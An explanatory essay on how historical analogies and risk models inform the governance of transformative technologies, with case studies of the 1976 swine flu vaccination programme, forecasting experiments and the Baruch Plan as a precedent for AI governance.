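# Historical analogies and risk models as tools for governing transformative technologies

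## What historical analogies and risk models are, and why technology policy relies on them

In technology policy, a historical analogy is an argument that applies a lesson from a past episode to a new technology. A risk model is an explicit chain of steps from a source of danger to a harm, with estimates of how likely each step is and how bad the harm would be. Governments, scientists and companies use one or, often, both when a technology is too new to have a track record. The stakes are highest with transformative technologies, such as electricity or nuclear weapons. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) defines these as technologies that change "the shape of human affairs", and suggests that artificial intelligence (AI) and synthetic biology may join them.

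### The Collingridge dilemma

Both tools address a problem of timing that the British scholar David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still steer it easily, but they do not know what harm it will do. An essay in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes Collingridge on this stage: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Later the harm is plain, but industries and habits have grown up around the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive.

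Collingridge used the car as his example. In 1908 its design was easy to change, but nobody could have predicted what it would do to the air. Now that the damage is well known, few people can do much about it quickly. Collingridge gave up on prediction and advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes come to light soon and cost little to undo. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that following this advice still requires foresight. Keeping a technology correctable costs money, and deciding how much to spend requires some idea of how frequent and how bad the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have put a price on monitoring air pollution. Croy's solution is to treat foresight as a matter of degree. The electric car of 1990 was also a new technology, but people could forecast its effects far better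 than those of the car in 1908.

Experience since 1980 mostly supports Croy. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that regulators controlled new technologies best when the harm came through a familiar mechanism. A novel engine still gives off gases that chemists understand: "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements." Regulators did worse when the mechanism was previously unknown, as when Molina and Rowland worked out in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons destroy stratospheric ozone. Even successful regulation came late. Countries put millions of polluting cars on the road before cleaning them up, which is tolerable only if the damage can be dealt with later.

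So a regulator who must act early does not need to know everything about the new technology. Knowing how it could do harm already helps a lot, and that knowledge can come from elsewhere.

### Source, target and mechanism

A historical analogy compares a past episode, called the source, with a new technology, called the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an analogy as a mapping that pairs objects, properties and relations in the source with counterparts in the target. Someone arguing by analogy starts from known similarities between the two and infers that some further feature of the source plausibly belongs to the target too. In 1785, for example, the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

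The similarities Reid lists are real, but they do little to explain why the Earth has life, and a list twice as long would have the same defect. The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore asked for a causal link, within the source, between the features the two cases share and the feature someone wants to infer in the target. A shared feature that caused the harm in the source could also cause it in the target, but one that merely accompanied the harm gives no reason to expect it there.

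A similarity can even weaken an analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple life could exist on Mars. Mars is colder now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, which makes it more like Antarctica, but life was more likely on the warmer early Mars because cold hinders life.

Psychologists make the same distinction between surface and structure. Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, give the example of a dishwasher, which looks like a clothes dryer but works quite differently. Water rises in a bathtub as long as more flows in than drains out, and carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere the same way, though the two look nothing alike. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike.

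Asbestos and carbon nanotubes illustrate the difference. Nanotubes are tiny cylinders of carbon that manufacturers already use in many products. Some look like asbestos fibres, which cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs, but the resemblance alone does not make them dangerous. *Carbon Nanotubes and Other Engineered Nanoparticles Induced Pathophysiology on Mesothelial Cells*, a review of the toxicology, reports that macrophages, the immune cells that clear away debris, cannot fully engulf a fibre longer than about 10 micrometres, and that the failed attempt contributes to chronic inflammation. If length is the mechanism, long nanotubes should behave like long asbestos fibres, and short or tangled ones should not.

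*Asbestos, carbon nanotubes and the pleural mesothelium* describes an experiment in which Poland and colleagues injected long and short forms of asbestos and carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice. The long nanotubes caused at least as much inflammation and scarring as long asbestos, while short asbestos and short, tangled nanotubes caused no significant inflammation. A different team injected rats with nanotubes under one micrometre long and found no mesothelioma two years later, which is what the length mechanism would predict, according to *Toxicology of Nanomaterials*. This evidence is limited because Poland's team looked for inflammation after a week, not for cancer, and both teams injected the nanotubes rather than having the animals inhale them. Still, the length mechanism distinguished more dangerous from less dangerous forms of the same material, which a comparison of appearances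 could not have done.

Hesse's condition is probably too strict as a general rule. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve similarities between lightning and the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. He had no causal theory linking the two, but he correctly guessed that metal points would attract lightning too. He wrote "Let the experiment be made", and it was possible to make it. A government worried about an engineered pandemic cannot test an analogy this way, so it has to rely much more on understanding the causal mechanism.

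### Risk models and expected loss

A risk model describes how a harm could happen as a series of steps and assigns numbers to them. Analysts usually summarize the result as the expected loss, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

Suppose a dam stands above a town. Engineers estimate that a flood large enough to threaten it occurs once in 100 years, and that the spillway gates jam in one such flood out of 50. The chance of failure in any year is then 1/100 × 1/50, or 1 in 5,000. If a failure would kill 1,000 people, the expected loss is 1,000 × 1/5,000 = 0.2 deaths a year. This is an average, since the town would probably go a very long time without any deaths and then might lose 1,000 people at once. It lets the engineers compare the dam with other dangers and estimate how much a better gate is worth.

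The second number in the chain has to be the chance that the gates jam *during a great flood*, not on an ordinary day. If the storm that brings the flood also cuts the power to the gates, they may jam one time in five, and the expected loss is ten times higher. Reactor engineers trace such dependencies with fault trees, diagrams that work back from an accident to the component failures that could cause it.

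Multiplying probability by harm can give a large expected loss even when a catastrophe is very unlikely. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing all eight billion people alive gives an expected loss of 8,000 deaths a year. Beckstead and Ord (2014), in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, a chapter for the British government's chief scientific adviser, argue along these lines that even an extremely small risk of human extinction can carry an unacceptable expected loss. They add that nobody can learn to manage such a risk by trial and error. The weakness of this reasoning is that no one can tell by observation whether the chance is one in a million or one in a billion. That difference changes the expected loss from 8,000 deaths a year to eight.

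When modellers have no frequencies to count, they ask specialists for estimates, a practice called expert elicitation when it follows a structured procedure. Beckstead and Ord discuss a less structured case, a 2012 survey that asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers about machines able to do most human jobs. Twenty-nine replied, and their median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome for humanity was 8%. Beckstead and Ord did not take the figure at face value, because few of those asked had replied and their expertise was in building AI systems, not in forecasting the effects of such systems on society.

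Philosophers of science distinguish models from analogies by their aims. On Daniela Bailer-Jones's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts, an analogy has to make a conclusion plausible, while a model has to predict or explain and is judged by how well it handles the data. Policy work combines the two. The one-in-50 figure for the gates has to come from other dams, and somebody must decide which dams are similar enough to count. Forecasters call that set of past cases the reference class, and choosing it is reasoning by analogy, even if the rest of the estimate is arithmetic.

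### From a case to a reusable concept

A case becomes useful beyond itself once someone has taken a mechanism out of it and said where the mechanism should hold. The asbestos work went through the whole sequence:

1. Describe the case. People who breathed in asbestos fell ill with cancers of the lung and its lining.
2. Isolate the mechanism. Macrophages cannot engulf long fibres, and the tissue stays inflamed.
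3. State the conditions. The fibres must exceed a certain length.
4. Name it. Toxicologists speak of the "fibre pathogenicity paradigm".
5. Test it on another case. Poland and colleagues tried it on nanotubes.
6. Record where it fails. Short and tangled nanotubes fall outside it, though they may still harm the lungs in other ways.

Naming a pattern helps people recall the right precedent, which they are otherwise poor at doing. Gentner and Smith describe a 1980 experiment in which Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave people a hard puzzle. About 10% solved it unaided, compared with about 30% of those who had first read a story with an analogous solution. When the experimenters hinted that the story might help, the share rose to around 90%. Most people who had read the story had the answer in memory but did not think of it, because people are usually reminded of an old case by similar objects and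 settings. An official who asks "what does this remind me of?" will therefore tend to recall a case that looks similar. A label such as "stock-and-flow system", for the bathtub pattern, gives people another cue for recalling relevant cases.

Stating the conditions is harder in politics than in toxicology. Falleti and Lynch (2009), in *Context and Causal Mechanisms in Political Analysis*, treat mechanisms as "portable concepts" that apply across cases, but insist that a mechanism's outcome depends on its setting. One of their examples is the habit of taking other people's actions as a sign of what is worth doing. Sociologists have found it in bank runs, doctors' adoption of a new drug and the growth of protest movements, so the same mechanism can ruin a sound bank or spread a good medicine. Someone who identifies the mechanism without specifying the conditions will see it everywhere but be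 unable to predict what it will do.

### Fifty-five analogies for AI

Most analogies in public debate have not gone through any of these steps. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (2023), Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies used for AI and sorted them into five themes. Many are metaphors rather than historical comparisons, but Maas treats the two together because both carry over expectations from something familiar.

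| Theme | Some of the analogies | What one of them brings forward |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | Black box, brain, alien, trick | Black box: limits to explanation and accountability |
| How it works | Agent, evolutionary process, "stochastic parrot" | Parrot: bias, and imitation without understanding |
| How people relate to it | Tool, animal, legal person, "mind children" | Tool: reliability and ordinary engineering |
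| What it is for | Judge, weapon, new electricity, strategic asset like nuclear weapons | Strategic asset: races between states, proliferation |
| What its side effects are | Pollutant, usurper of human decisions, existential risk | Pollutant: damage to the online information supply |

Maas traces the influence of analogies and metaphors through five stages of policy. At the stage of invention, engineers and investors stayed with electric vehicles in the early 2000s partly because of the phrase "computer on wheels". A metaphor next affects which disciplines study a technology, and then which problems reach the agenda. Campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines benefited from describing the visceral injuries these weapons cause, while campaigners against "killer robots" have had less success with the same approach. When officials design a policy, a regulator who thinks of AI as a product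 will turn to product-safety law, which tends to miss dangers that arise during development. The last stage is legislation and the courts. In copyright suits over AI image generators, plaintiffs called the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of artists' work, which implies infringement, while the other side compared them to an art inspector who takes measurements and keeps no copies, which implies none.

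Metaphors for a technology can help create new institutions. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, summarizing Maas, reports that the American military's use of "cyberspace" presented the internet as another domain of conflict alongside land and sea, which helped justify the creation of US Cyber Command. Comparing AI with nuclear weapons may also lead to new institutions. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) reports that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a guide for governing AI when an interviewer asked whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer.

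It is hard to say how strong the effect is. In most of Maas's cases, a metaphor and a policy appear together, which is weak evidence that one produced the other. He does cite a 2011 experiment on a different subject, crime. Participants who read about crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order responses, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. A smaller majority of the second group still favoured law and order. Maas wants policymakers to ask which features a comparison hides and which other comparisons they might have chosen, but he does not look for one correct metaphor. Later authors have turned this habit of questioning into procedures for testing analogies.

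### Few cases and no counterfactuals

Even careful users of history face two difficulties that better procedure does not remove. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI and finds both. Zaidi and Dafoe raise one of them, the n=1 problem. Nuclear weapons have arrived only once, and a single case cannot show which of its many features mattered.

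A calculation by Beckstead and Ord shows how much a longer record helps in estimating risk. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had carried a 1-in-500 chance of wiping them out in each century, the chance of surviving this long would have been (1 − 1/500)^2,000, which is under 2%. The natural risk is therefore probably lower than 1 in 500 per century. This method doesn't work for nuclear war, because the record covers less than one century. The record does contain President Kennedy's later remark that the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis had seemed to him "somewhere between one out of three and even".

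The other difficulty, which Hatz takes from Ord, is that history offers no direct counterfactuals, because nobody can rerun an episode with one decision changed. The problem is most serious when a precaution seems to have worked. Before physicists began colliding heavy nuclei at Brookhaven National Laboratory and at CERN, the European centre for particle physics, experts examined a suggestion that the collisions might destroy the Earth. They judged the experiments safe, and the experiments went ahead without destroying it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that this outcome is equally consistent with a sound assessment and with luck.

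## The 1976 swine flu programme and the procedures for testing an analogy

In 1976 the United States government set out to vaccinate its whole population against an influenza pandemic that never came. The officials behind the programme had the 1918 pandemic in mind but never properly tested the comparison. Joseph Califano, who took over the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare the next year, asked Richard Neustadt, a Harvard scholar of the presidency, and the physician Harvey Fineberg to work out how his predecessors had reached their decision.

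### From Fort Dix to a national programme

In January 1976 a respiratory illness spread among Army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. One man refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Some of the sick had that winter's ordinary flu, but the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found swine flu in four samples, including the dead man's. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) explain in *The Swine Flu Affair* why this alarmed the CDC. The virus had apparently passed from person to person, and nobody under 50 was likely to have antibodies against it. Experts believed that a virus of this type had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed some 20 million people worldwide and 500,000 in the United States, many of them young adults.

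By early March investigators had confirmed 13 cases, one of them fatal. Antibody tests suggested that the virus had infected as many as 500 recruits, though *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) says only that it had infected more than 200. Investigators looked for the virus in the surrounding towns, at other Army camps and abroad, and found no other case of one person catching it from another.

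Two theories made a pandemic seem due. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza specialist, had just written in the *New York Times* that pandemics came every eleven years, in 1946, 1957 and 1968. Other researchers thought that old strains returned once enough people had grown up without immunity to them. The evidence for both theories was thin. Specialists had reasonable observations of only three pandemics (1918, 1957 and 1968), and the first two were 39 years apart.

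The CDC's outside advisers on immunization met on 10 March. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, according to Neustadt and Fineberg's chapter *Sencer Decides*, but none of them gave a number aloud. One member, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make the government stockpile the vaccine instead of giving it to everyone, and nobody answered him. David Sencer, the CDC's director, chaired the meeting. He and his staff had dismissed stockpiling the day before. They reasoned that a shot takes two weeks to give immunity, while flu develops within days of infection, and they expected air travellers to carry the virus across the country before clinics could respond.

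Sencer then wrote a memo asking for $134 million to immunize 213 million people in three months. He presented this as a single "go or no go" decision, due within two weeks. Only manufacturing needed a decision that soon, because vaccine makers grew the virus in hens' eggs and had to secure a supply. The decision to start injections could wait, since they could not begin before the summer.

Officials described the danger in stronger terms as the message moved up the government. In his memo, Sencer turned the advisers' unspoken odds into a "strong possibility". On 15 March, five days after the advisers met, Secretary David Mathews wrote to the president's budget director that "we will see a return of the 1918 flu virus" and that it would kill a million Americans, a figure he reached by roughly doubling the 1918 toll to match a doubled population. Neustadt and Fineberg trace these steps in *Cooper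 Endorses* and mention no new evidence about the virus in those five days. They do describe a staff meeting that broke up into family stories about 1918, and they report that Theodore Cooper, an assistant secretary for health, had heard ghastly tales of that year from his father. President Gerald Ford announced the programme before the end of the month.

Sencer and Donald Millar, the CDC official who planned the vaccinations, later disputed part of this. They said that the CDC deliberately played down 1918 and that a member of Mathews's staff raised it with the White House. The memo is evidence against their account, because the second item on its list of facts links the new virus to the 1918–19 pandemic and gives the number of Americans that pandemic killed.

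### Forty million vaccinations and no pandemic

Vaccination began late, on 1 October, because the manufacturers had refused to release the vaccine until the government protected them against lawsuits. On 11 October three people over 70 died in Pittsburgh shortly after receiving shots at the same clinic. Nine states suspended vaccination. The deaths were a coincidence. Such coincidences are bound to happen when millions of elderly people visit clinics, but officials had not warned the public to expect them.

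By mid-December more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. Investigators had found only one new case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs. Then doctors in Minnesota and elsewhere began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that usually starts in the legs, among people who had recently had the shot. A quick survey of neurologists in eleven states suggested that vaccinated people were at higher risk. Officials could not quantify the risk, so they could not describe it on a consent form, and on 16 December they suspended the programme. *Starting and Stopping*, the chapter on these months, treats the suspension as effectively the end of the programme.

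About 500 vaccinated people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome and more than 30 of them died, according to reports cited in History News Network's *Lessons From a Plague That Wasn't*. Some would have fallen ill anyway, since the country had an estimated 5,000 cases a year. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk at about one death for every two million people vaccinated.

The vaccine's risk was so small that even a low probability of a pandemic could have justified vaccination. If there was a 2% chance that the virus would spread and, if it did, a 2% chance that it would be as deadly as in 1918, then on Mathews's figure of a million deaths the expected loss would be 0.02 × 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 400 deaths, before counting any milder pandemic. Vaccinating 213 million people at one death per two million would have killed about 107. Nobody knew the vaccine's death rate in March, and no flu vaccine prevents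 every death, but the low probability of a pandemic does not by itself show that Sencer was wrong. He and Millar still maintained in 2006 that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact.

In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg accept that the government had reason to start making vaccine, but argue that it should have decided separately whether to inject it. It could have held off vaccinating until a trigger announced in advance, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Whether waiting would have worked depends on how fast the states could have vaccinated people. Sencer's staff thought even a short delay could be fatal, while leading sceptics in the states said afterwards that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months if swine flu had reappeared. Vice President Nelson Rockefeller suggested asking a military logistics officer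 whether the country could do it in two to four weeks, but nobody followed this up.

### Neustadt and May's lists

Neustadt later wrote *Thinking in Time* (1986) with the historian Ernest May, and swine flu is one of its cases. The book offers officials a routine for slowing down before they act on a comparison. As The Good Men Project outlines it, they write down what they know, do not know and assume. They then list the similarities and differences between the present and the past episode, review the history of the issue, and test their assumptions again before deciding. The table applies the lists to what officials could have known by 10 March 1976.

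| List | Possible entries | What the entries flag |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 13 confirmed cases, one fatal; up to 500 infections; no spread found outside Fort Dix | One death is 8% of confirmed cases but only 0.2% of 500 infections |
| Unclear | Whether the virus will spread; how severe it will be | Spread and severity need separate estimates |
| Presumed | A new strain always brings a pandemic; vaccination must start before the virus returns | Three pandemics are little evidence for the first; a logistics expert could check the second |
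| Likenesses to 1918 | A related virus; young adults without immunity | Neither settles severity: swine-type flu was mild when last seen, in the 1920s |
| Differences from 1918 | Antibiotics for bacterial pneumonia; a vaccine; months of warning | Doubling the 1918 death toll ignores all of them |

The entry about severity matters most. The similarities with 1918 gave some reason to expect the virus to spread, because a population without antibodies is easy to infect, but almost no reason to expect it to kill on the scale of 1918. Nobody knew what had made the 1918 strain so deadly, and no laboratory could measure virulence. In his letter, Mathews treated spread and severity as a single risk.

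Neustadt and Fineberg suggest two ways to test a presumption once it is written down. Advisers can each put a probability on it and explain why their numbers differ, or they can answer Alexander's question about what evidence would change their course. Doctors may be more willing to answer Alexander's question, since Sencer and Cooper were proud of having refused to give Mathews a probability. An answer in March would also have given Ford grounds to reconsider in the summer, when no swine flu had appeared. Instead Cooper kept telling him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability unknown, which no good news could disprove.

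The lists might not have changed the first decision. Neustadt and Fineberg think some positive response was certain in March, given what was in everyone's mind. Neustadt and May knew how hard an analogy can be to resist. In a passage reproduced in *ALLURING_ANALOGS* (2015), they rank analogies by allure and put at the top the "irresistible" comparison that American leaders drew with the 1930s when North Korea invaded the South in 1950.

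### Khong on what decision-makers do with an analogy

Korea itself became the precedent fifteen years later, when President Lyndon Johnson's advisers were deciding whether to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. Yuen Foong Khong studied those decisions in *Analogies at War* (1992) and distinguished six ways an analogy can help a decision-maker. It can help define the situation, show what is at stake and suggest a response. It can also help the decision-maker judge how likely each option is to succeed, whether it is morally right and what dangers it carries.

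The Korean War performed all six for Johnson's advisers. Through it, they saw Vietnam as another case of a communist North attacking its southern neighbour, with the credibility of American promises at stake. The comparison suggested that American troops could save the South and that sending them was right. It also carried a warning, because China had entered the Korean War when American forces approached its border. Khong puts great weight on that warning because fear of another Chinese intervention explains why Johnson chose gradual bombing and a limited ground war over the harsher options that some of his military advisers preferred. A general wish to stop communism explains only why the United States intervened. George Ball, a senior State Department official, offered the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 as a better precedent, which suggested that the South's government was too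 weak to save and that a large Western army could lose. He did not persuade his colleagues.

Politicians may choose a policy first and look for a precedent afterwards. *Governing by Looking Back* (Brändström, Bynander and 't Hart, 2004) describes how Khong tested for this by comparing what officials said in public with what they said in private. An analogy that appears in diaries and internal discussions, where officials have no public to win over, was probably part of their thinking. This is good evidence but not proof, because officials also try to persuade one another in private.

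The swine flu records show the analogy being used both to think and to persuade. Cooper and his deputy had nobody to convince when they traded their fathers' stories of 1918, so the memory probably shaped how they saw the danger. Sencer's memo was also internal, but he wrote it to get a decision from the White House. Of Khong's six tasks, the memory of 1918 helped most with defining the stakes. It was far less useful for judging whether mass vaccination would succeed, since nobody in 1918 had tried it with a working vaccine, and it was no help in foreseeing lawsuits or side effects.

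Chance can decide which episode people remember. Brändström and colleagues describe how fourteen European governments imposed diplomatic sanctions on Austria in 2000 because Jörg Haider's far-right party was joining its government. Leaders kept comparing Haider with Hitler, and a conference on the Holocaust happened to be meeting in Stockholm that week. The fourteen governments dropped the sanctions after seven months, when three appointed experts found that Austria's new government was behaving democratically. A similar coincidence occurred in 1976, when a new history of the 1918 pandemic had just come out. Mathews sent copies to colleagues and gave one to Ford.

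### Green and Armstrong's experiment

Neustadt and May offered good reasons for their routine but no controlled test of whether it improves predictions. The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested a simpler procedure. They suspected that people left to themselves stop at the first analogy that supports what they already expect. One of their examples is an American oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, which officials approved after looking only at Milford Haven, a British port with similar traffic. Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground near it and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

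*Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) sets out a procedure in which an administrator writes a short, neutral description of the target situation and recruits experts, preferably at least five. Each expert lists as many similar past cases as possible, notes how each one resembles and differs from the target, and rates its similarity from 0 to 10. The expert also marks which of the target's possible outcomes each past case corresponds to. The administrator then derives a forecast by a fixed rule. In the experiment, the rule was to use the outcome of the case the expert had rated most similar, so the experts did not make the final prediction themselves.

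Green and Armstrong tried this on eight real conflicts, most of them disguised so that the experts would not recognize them. The experts chose from between three and six possible outcomes. Some worked through the procedure, while others made their predictions without it.

| Conflict | Correct by chance | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bid for a telephone company | 25% | 0% | 8% |
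| Artists occupying a gallery | 17% | 10% | 27% |
| Athletes demanding 55% of revenue | 25% | 18% | 57% |
| Employee contesting a downgraded job | 25% | 31% | 36% |
| Manufacturer weighing new plants | 33% | 36% | 38% |
| New way of selling appliances in supermarkets | 33% | 38% | 50% |
| Two countries disputing a dam's water | 33% | 50% | 92% |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33% | 73% | 57% |
| Average | 28% | 32% | 46% |

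Unaided experts did barely better than guessing. Experts who used structured analogies did better than unaided experts in seven of the eight conflicts, though the water dispute accounts for much of the gap. Without it, the averages are about 29% for unaided experts and 39% for those who used structured analogies.

Accuracy depended heavily on how many cases an expert could recall. Experts who thought of only one analogy were right 38% of the time, hardly better than the 34% for those who tried and thought of none. Accuracy rose to 56% for those with two or more, and to 60% if they also had first-hand knowledge of the closest one. Neither years of experience in managing conflicts nor discussing the problem with colleagues helped.

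The fixed rule also helped. In 22 cases, experts made a prediction that contradicted their own analogies, and only 25% of those predictions were right. Applying the rule to the same experts' analogies produced correct predictions 45% of the time.

These results are promising but tentative. The 60% figure is based on 23 forecasts. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to methods at random, and they counted those who could think of no analogy as unaided. Experts who can recall several similar disputes may know more about such disputes, so part of the improvement may come from their knowledge rather than the method.

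Another method did at least as well without experts. For his doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green (2003) had students play the parties to the same kinds of conflict and used the outcome they reached as the forecast. Across 105 forecasts, this method was right 62% of the time, while game theorists, who analyse conflicts mathematically, were right about a third of the time. The experts Green consulted had expected experts to forecast better than students whatever the method.

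None of this directly tests forecasts about technologies. Each conflict in the study depended on a few people's decisions and had a short list of possible outcomes, and many experts had experienced similar conflicts. Someone estimating the harm from a new technology may have no such list and no first-hand experience of a similar case, and may wait decades to learn the answer. Role-playing also cannot show whether a virus will spread, because that does not depend on what the players want.

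The findings apply better to the conflicts that technologies cause. The vaccine manufacturers' refusal to deliver without legal protection surprised Ford's officials, but it was a bargaining problem much like those in the experiment. If a few people had played the roles of the manufacturers and their insurers in March, they might have foreseen it. For other problems, the most useful lesson is probably to ask for several precedents before choosing one.

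### Reference-class forecasting

With enough precedents, a forecaster can count outcomes instead of picking the closest match, a method called reference-class forecasting. Green and Armstrong retell a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was on a team in Israel designing a school course on decision-making. The members estimated that they would need 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the member with the most experience of such projects how similar teams had fared. The member said that about 40% had given up and none of the others had finished in under seven years.

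Out of 100 such teams, about 40 would never finish and the other 60 would take at least seven years. The record did not support a forecast of 30 months, and nobody had raised the 40% chance of never finishing. The team took eight years. Its most experienced member had known the figures but had not used them until Kahneman asked.

Kahneman's colleague could count other curriculum projects, which are much alike. Choosing what to count was harder in March 1976, and different choices gave very different estimates of the chance of a pandemic. New strains had appeared in 1957 and 1968, and a pandemic had followed each time, which suggests that one was almost certain. Doctors had documented swine flu in people in 1974 and 1975, and no pandemic had followed, which suggests a chance close to zero. Counting calendar years gives three pandemics in the 58 years from 1918 to 1975, or about 5% a year,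 which is well within the range the advisers privately had in mind.

How the virus spread helps to choose between the two classes. The patients of 1974 and 1975 had caught it through close contact with pigs, whereas at Fort Dix it had passed between people, so the reassuring class was a poor match. The alarming class was flawed because specialists knew about the strains of 1957 and 1968 from the pandemics they had caused. If another new strain had infected a few hundred people and died out, probably nobody would have noticed, and it would be missing from the count. Researchers who compare many technologies have the same problem when failures are better recorded than near misses.

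Officials needed a reference class of new strains that had spread among people in one place and then apparently stopped, but Fort Dix was the only case anyone had seen.

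## The Baruch Plan and the use of nuclear history for AI

People looking for precedents for governing AI have few cases to draw on, and many turn to the Baruch Plan. In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put the most dangerous parts of nuclear technology under an international authority. The plan had failed by the end of the year. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study it because it is a rare case of great powers holding serious talks on avoiding an arms race in a new technology, and because influential Americans were willing to consider giving up their country's monopoly.

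### From Bohr's appeals to the Soviet bomb

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed international control of the atomic bomb while it was still being developed. In 1944 he met British Prime Minister Winston Churchill and President Franklin Roosevelt, and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the project before an arms race began. He wanted scientists to exchange information freely and governments to offer some guarantee of common security, but he did not say how anyone would check for cheating. Churchill thought him "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Bohr believed he had impressed Roosevelt, but Roosevelt mainly concluded that Bohr might be a security risk.

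In July 1945 the Americans tested an atomic bomb in New Mexico, after physicists had calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In August the Americans dropped two bombs on Japan. Officials then began writing their own plans. Secretary of State James Byrnes had hoped the bomb would give him leverage over the Soviet Union. When it didn't, he took up a plan by Vannevar Bush, the government's senior science administrator, to share knowledge in stages and finally convert American bombs to peaceful uses. In December Stalin agreed that the United Nations should form an Atomic Energy Commission.

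Byrnes then set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. They asked a small group of consultants to draft a proposal. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, led the group and had to teach the others how atomic energy worked before they could write anything.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 started from the premise that inspection alone could not keep countries from making bombs. It therefore proposed that a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, do the dangerous work itself. The authority would own every uranium mine and refinery and run all plants with a military use. Countries could keep power stations, which the authority would supply with "denatured" fuel that Oppenheimer believed bomb-makers could not use. The authority would also spread its plants across several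 countries, so that no single country would gain a decisive lead if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil. Denaturing later proved unworkable, so the report's line between safe and dangerous activities rested partly on a technical mistake.

President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report and rewrote parts of it to favour American security and private industry. Days after he presented the revised plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a rival one.

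| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines and refineries | The authority owns them | Private industry runs them, with licences or inspections | No international ownership |
| American bombs | The US gives them up in the last stage | The US gives them up late, after a survey of Soviet resources | The US destroys them within three months |
| Response to cheating | A balance of plants among countries limits the damage | "Swift, and sure punishment", possibly an atomic attack | Each country punishes violators under its own law |
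| Security Council veto | No change | No veto on atomic matters | The veto stays |

Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, saw that the order of steps in Baruch's plan was one-sided. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play: the Americans did not know how far its scientists had got or how much uranium it had. Baruch was asking the Soviets to show both cards before the Americans decided whether to continue. Gromyko's timetable was just as one-sided, since it required the United States to disarm almost at once. Historians think the Soviet government proposed it for propaganda and never expected the Americans to accept.

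Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which critics such as Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought hardly mattered. If a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war, whatever the Security Council's rules. In the December 1946 vote on the plan, ten countries supported it. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, which surprised most American intelligence analysts. The United States responded by developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The combined stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

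Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to strike if they decided to destroy the Soviet programme, a problem political scientists call the transparency-security trade-off. Zaidi and Dafoe think only very different circumstances could have produced an agreement, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two superpowers of equal strength.

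### The weaker agency of 1957

In a 1953 speech, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a smaller bargain, later known as "Atoms for Peace". Countries would get help with civilian nuclear technology if they promised not to use it for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, grew out of this speech. It owns no national mines or power stations and cannot stop a government from building a bomb. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, the nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda (2026) describes the agency's core verification task as the timely detection of significant quantities of material leaving civilian use.

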